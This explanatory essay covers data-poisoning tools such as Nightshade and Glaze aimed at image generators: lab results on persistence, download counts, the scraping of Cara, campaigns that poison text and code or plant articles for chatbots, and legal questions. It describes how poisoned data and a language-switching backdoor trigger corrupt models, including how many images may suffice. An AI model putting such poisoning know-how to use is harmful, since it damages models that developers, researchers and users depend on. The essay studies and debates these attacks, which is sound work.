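*Nightshade*'s effect wears off slowly when the trainer keeps updating the model with clean images. The attack still succeeded 84% of the time after 200,000 of them, but the test favoured the poisoner. Shan and colleagues used 500 poisoned images, five times the usual 100, and drew the clean images at random from LAION-5B, so few of them showed the poisoned concept. If the concept's name appeared in 0.1% of captions, the clean images included only about 200 pictures of it, fewer than half the number of poisoned ones. A trainer who knew which concept was poisoned could instead collect thousands of clean pictures of it, which should weaken the effect much faster than a random sample.

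The language-switching trigger also faded slowly when the text model trained on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The trigger had at first worked almost every time, however the researchers mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training, but how quickly it faded depended on the mixture. They compared only three mixtures, so they couldn't tell which features made the effect last.

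## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

Artists have downloaded *Glaze* and *Nightshade* millions of times, so the web certainly contains altered pictures. However, there seems to be no public report that they have damaged an image generator in everyday use.

### How many people use the tools

People downloaded *Nightshade* 250,000 times in the first five days after its release in January 2024, according to Shan. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025) reported that by March 2025, *Nightshade* had passed 2 million downloads and *Glaze* 5 million. University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* later gave a figure of almost 7 million for *Glaze*. In June 2025, the University of Cambridge put the combined total for the two tools at almost 9 million.

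These totals are a poor guide to how many altered pictures artists have posted. Someone who installs every new version may be counted several times, and someone who tries the program once counts as much as someone who treats every picture. The totals also leave out artists without a suitable computer who use WebGlaze, a free service that processes pictures on the University of Chicago's machines, because they don't download the program.

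Also, most of the downloads are of *Glaze*, which targets fine-tuning and is less likely to affect a large model. Shan found that *Glaze*-style perturbations work little better than simple mislabelling when they make up a small part of a base model's training data.

The best-known platform to offer *Glaze* is Cara, a social network and portfolio site for artists. It built the tool into its upload page in December 2023 so that artists could apply it to a whole post at once, according to PetaPixel's *Cara’s Glaze Integration Provides Artists Protection Against AI Scraping* (2023). Arts Help reported that Cara switched the feature off for a time in 2024, when a rush of new users overloaded the site. In June 2026, Cara's App Store listing still advertised the feature but didn't mention *Nightshade*, which artists run as a separate program on Windows or Mac.

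The team has kept *Glaze* working on graphics cards released in 2025. The Glaze website was still online in early November 2026, but its front page had no announcement of an update to *Nightshade*.

### Altered pictures in training sets

Some altered pictures have probably reached a training set through the website Cara. Nanda (2026) reports in *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* that people scraped the site three times in August 2026, although it carries "NoAI" tags that ask scrapers to stay away. The first scraper, known as Heft, took more than 12 million images to share with developers of image generators. He later apologised and removed them. A copycat then posted another set on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, and it was still there in late August despite many requests to take it down.

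Nanda doesn't report whether any of these images were perturbed. Some probably were, since Cara had offered *Glaze* for much of the previous three years. Anyone with a detector like LightShed could count the perturbed images in the copy on Hugging Face, but there seems to be no published count and no public record of a model trained on the set.

The large open datasets are less likely to contain altered images. The lists of image addresses in LAION-5B and DataComp are older than both tools, so an altered image can get in only if someone has replaced the file at a listed address. Companies that have run their own crawls since 2024 could have collected many more altered images, but they don't publish their collections.

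Researchers have also tested perturbed images on commercial services. Shan describes a test on Scenario.gg, which fine-tunes a generator on pictures that a customer uploads. The service imitated artists well from unprotected work but badly from work treated with *Glaze*. Fawkes, the same laboratory's tool for photographs of faces, was highly effective against face-recognition services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. These tests show that perturbations can work on software the researchers didn't build. But the researchers chose and uploaded the training pictures themselves, so the perturbed images didn't have to get past a scraper's filters or affect a model trained on millions of clean images as well.

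### No reported damage

Few attacks of any kind on machine learning have happened outside the laboratory. In a 2023 talk on his work with colleagues, Nicholas Carlini counted roughly 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning but "almost no 'real' attacks". He blamed this on researchers studying what an attack could do without asking whether anyone could carry it out.

The lack of reports about damaged generators is only weak evidence that none exist. Outsiders can't search a private training set, and the public summaries that European law requires are often missing or vague. A company that found poisoned images could delete them, or return to an earlier version of its model, without telling anyone. The *Nightshade* team also told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about the attack before publishing it, which gave these large developers time to prepare.

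Users might not recognise the damage either. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research group, expected poisoning to cause symptoms such as six-legged dogs, deformed couches and badly drawn hands, but generators made all of these mistakes before *Nightshade* existed. Even a suspicious user would struggle to prove the cause. *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* (Wright, 2026) describes a study in which two researchers compared generated images with "counterfactuals" to see whether particular training pictures had determined the result. They concluded that nobody can draw a direct causal link between a particular work and an image from a diffusion model. If that is right, an artist can't show that a generator copied their picture, and a developer would find it equally hard to trace a flawed image to one poisoned file.

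None of this suggests hidden damage is common, and a rough calculation gives some reason to doubt that it is. Suppose each of *Nightshade*'s first 2 million downloads led to ten poisoned pictures being posted, and four in every 1,000 reached a particular training set, the rate estimated earlier for average pictures. The set would then contain 80,000 poisoned images, or 160 for each of 500 concepts if they were spread evenly. Poisoning a common concept in a model trained from scratch may take about 20,000 images, so 160 would do almost nothing. They could matter in a small update, but only if most of them ended up in that update. Rare concepts, such as an illustrator's name, are more vulnerable.

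### Campaigns that use text and code

News about "AI poisoning" in 2026 has mostly concerned text and code. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that gives website owners links to hide in their pages. The links lead crawlers to a nearly endless supply of code with deliberate errors. A member of the project told *The Register* that the people behind it work for major American AI companies. *This free font "poisons" AI* (Foley, 2026) describes ShieldFont, a typeface meant to pollute unauthorised AI training.

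Other people plant text for chatbots to repeat. According to Novak (2026), in *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots*, some of the money Israel spends on influencing foreign opinion pays for articles that ChatGPT and Claude may pick up. Planted text can affect a deployed product. In February, for example, Google's AI Overviews told users about a cat that wears a top hat and speaks Cantonese (Wilkowski, 2026, *AI poisoning*). But AI Overviews summarises current search results, so a false web page can change its answers without changing the model. An image perturbation works only through training, so successes with text are little guide to what *Nightshade* can do.

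The campaigns also differ in purpose. On its website, Poison Fountain says it wants "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". According to MediaNama (2024), *Nightshade*'s developers say they want to make training on unlicensed pictures more expensive, not to break models. A trainer can avoid that expense by paying artists for clean copies. Poison Fountain offers AI companies no such option, so it is closer to sabotage than to deterrence.

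### The case for a deterrent

The idea for a tool like *Nightshade* came partly from the painter Karla Ortiz. According to Chicago magazine, she told Ben Zhao, who helps lead the Chicago laboratory, at an online meeting in 2022 that she would love a tool that made bananas appear whenever someone used her name as a prompt. Zhao, who developed *Nightshade* with Shan and colleagues, has compared it to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge.

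Shan argues that artists who ask scrapers to stay away have to find every copy of their work on every site, and that most platforms strip out the metadata that would carry the request. Large companies have promised to respect such requests, but smaller ones have little reason to. *Nightshade* doesn't depend on companies' cooperation. A few hundred poisoned images could be enough in the team's tests, so an artist can post them widely without knowing which site a company will scrape. Rights holders could also divide up the work. Disney, for example, might poison pictures of Cinderella and coordinate with other studios on mermaids. Several companies in creative industries have talked with the team about using the tool.

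This argument holds even if the poison can be removed. Shan borrows the idea of a "tussle" from David Clark, who wrote in 2002 that people with opposing interests will always compete to shape a system like the internet, and that engineers should design for that conflict. On this view, *Nightshade* succeeds if it gives artists some bargaining power. Shan concedes that the tools are "not foolproof" and that a skilled opponent can get around them.

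John Bambenek, who investigates threats for the security company Netenrich, doubts that such power lasts. In AI Business' *The Insidious Way Artists Can Thwart AI Training on Their Art*, he calls the protection of intellectual property a "game of whack-a-mole", in which someone finds a way past every successful technique against piracy. His own example, film piracy, partly supports Shan's side, because many people still pay for films even though copy protection never ended piracy. The outcome depends on whether removing the poison costs a trainer more than buying a licence, and a detector like LightShed makes removal much cheaper.

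The scraping of Cara is a small piece of evidence against deterrence. Scrapers came to the site three times in one month, even though it was known for offering *Glaze*. Heft gave up his collection because, according to Cara's founder, the photographer Zhang Jingna, he saw how much he had hurt people, not because the pictures were useless to him. The second scraper had never scraped a site before and used AI tools. *Glaze* isn't designed to deter that kind of collection, so the episode doesn't test *Nightshade*, but it shows that the people who build datasets may not be the people who train on them, and someone who gives a dataset away loses nothing if it later damages a model.

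### False confidence and damage to others

Hönig and colleagues fear that the tools give artists a false sense of safety, and so does Hanna Foerster, the lead developer of LightShed. She told the University of Cambridge that artists who use *Nightshade* are still at risk of having their work used without consent. Her colleague Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi wants researchers to improve attacks and defences together, with the help of artists.

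The *Nightshade* team gave the same warning when it released the tool, cautioning that AI companies would probably find ways around it, as MediaNama reported. Some of Zhao's public claims have been less careful. In a talk described by University of Chicago Magazine, he said that a model becomes useless for anything except random pixels once people have poisoned 500 prompts. The team's own experiment came close to this. After it poisoned 500 concepts in SDXL, the match between images and prompts scored 0.21, compared with 0.33 for the clean model and 0.20 for random noise. But that took 50,000 poisoned images, mixed with at most twice as many clean ones. An artist who hears only Zhao's claim could easily think that a popular commercial generator is close to collapse.

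A second objection is that poisoning could harm people who never scraped anything. In TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, Eric Hal Schwartz warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage". The damage from *Nightshade* spreads to related words, so poisoned pictures of a Ferrari could also spoil the generator's pictures of other cars for someone who uses it at work. The developers would reply that the trainer is responsible, because a company that had licensed its pictures would have nothing to fear. This is a fair answer for a large company that ignores opt-outs, but a weaker one for a university or volunteer group that builds an open model. These groups have the least money for detectors and licences, so they are likely to suffer most.

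Zhao has also said that *Nightshade* has no potential at all to interfere with traditional AI tools such as classifiers. That is too strong, because in the team's own tests the perturbation made the caption filter flag poisoned pictures more often than clean ones. Anyone training a medical or safety system on the same scraped pictures would want to test the effect directly.

Publishing *Nightshade* may also have helped attackers, because the paper reported that a few hundred images may be enough to corrupt a model. That is useful to anyone with a grudge or a commercial rival. However, the team informed the affected companies first, as is normal in security research, and attackers have easier methods, such as buying expired domains. The app also gives an attacker little help in choosing which model errors would be profitable.

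Wilkowski, arguing from the artists' side, accepts that people can often manipulate models by poisoning their data, but doubts that this counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made content online. *Nightshade*'s supporters would say that lawsuits take years and that artists need something to do in the meantime. Neither side can name a developer that bought licences because of the tool, or one that was ready to buy them and decided against it because of the tool.

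### Opt-outs and the removal of protection

European Union law gives artists a formal way to refuse the use of their work for text and data mining. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive allows anyone to copy works they can lawfully access for this purpose, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. For works on the web, the reservation should be machine-readable. The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations. Research organisations have a separate exception that rights holders can't opt out of.

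A perturbation alone is probably a poor way to reserve rights, because it contains no statement that rights are reserved and is meant to be hard to notice. Someone training a model could detect it with LightShed, but the law doesn't clearly require anyone to check. An artist in Europe would do better to add a machine-readable notice and keep the perturbation as a backup in case a scraper ignores the notice.

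Nanda notes that US law doesn't clearly forbid scraping public pages to train AI. Copyright gives artists even less help against imitation, because it protects particular works and not a style. *Glaze* tries to protect an artist's style, which the law mostly leaves others free to copy.

*Glaze*'s developers have suggested that American law might still forbid removing the perturbation. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) point to Section 1201 of the copyright statute, which bans circumventing technical measures that control access to a work. They argue that applying *Glaze* "likely qualifies" as both an opt-out and such a measure, but leave open whether Section 1201 applies. If a court decided that it does, a trainer who removed the perturbation could be liable for doing so, even if the training itself was lawful.

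The difficulty is the word "access". Under the statute, a measure controls access if people normally need the owner's authority to get at the work, as with an encrypted film. Anyone can open, view and copy a picture treated with *Glaze*, and the perturbation only makes it less useful for one purpose. The developers could reply that a model trained on the altered file never gets access to the artist's real style, but copyright doesn't protect style. No court seems to have ruled on the point.

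### Could posting a poisoned image be illegal?

The main American law on hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2020, Schneier's *Adversarial Machine Learning and the CFAA* included the abstract of a legal paper that listed poisoning among the attacks whose status under the act was uncertain, because courts disagreed about how to read it. A legal scholar has since argued in Lawfare that manipulating an AI system can be a crime under the act, but that argument concerns prompt injection, in which someone slips instructions into the text that a trained model reads.

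Much of the act deals with people who get into a computer without permission. Someone who posts a picture on their own website doesn't do this, because the scraper downloads the picture from their site. But another part applies to anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of information and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. "Damage" includes harm to the integrity of data or a program. A prosecutor could try to apply this to a poisoned image, but would have to show that the person who posted it caused the transmission, even though the trainer chose to download the file, and that they intended the harm.

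Intent could separate people who post technically identical files. An illustrator who alters their own drawings and announces that they don't want them used for training can say that they meant to keep trainers away. Someone who floods the web with poisoned pictures of traffic signs, hoping a car will misread one, has no such defence. Poison Fountain has said that it wants to inflict damage, which would make its members' position harder to defend, although its poison is code rather than images. *Nightshade*'s users are somewhere in between, since the tool deters scrapers only by threatening to harm their models. The developers describe the goal as licensing, which probably helps the users.

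European law has so far made developers responsible for guarding against data poisoning. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have suitable measures against it, but doesn't settle whether posting poisoned pictures is illegal. National computer misuse laws might apply. In Britain, it is an offence to intentionally impair a computer's operation through an unauthorised act, so a court would have to decide whether publishing your own picture on your own website is unauthorised.
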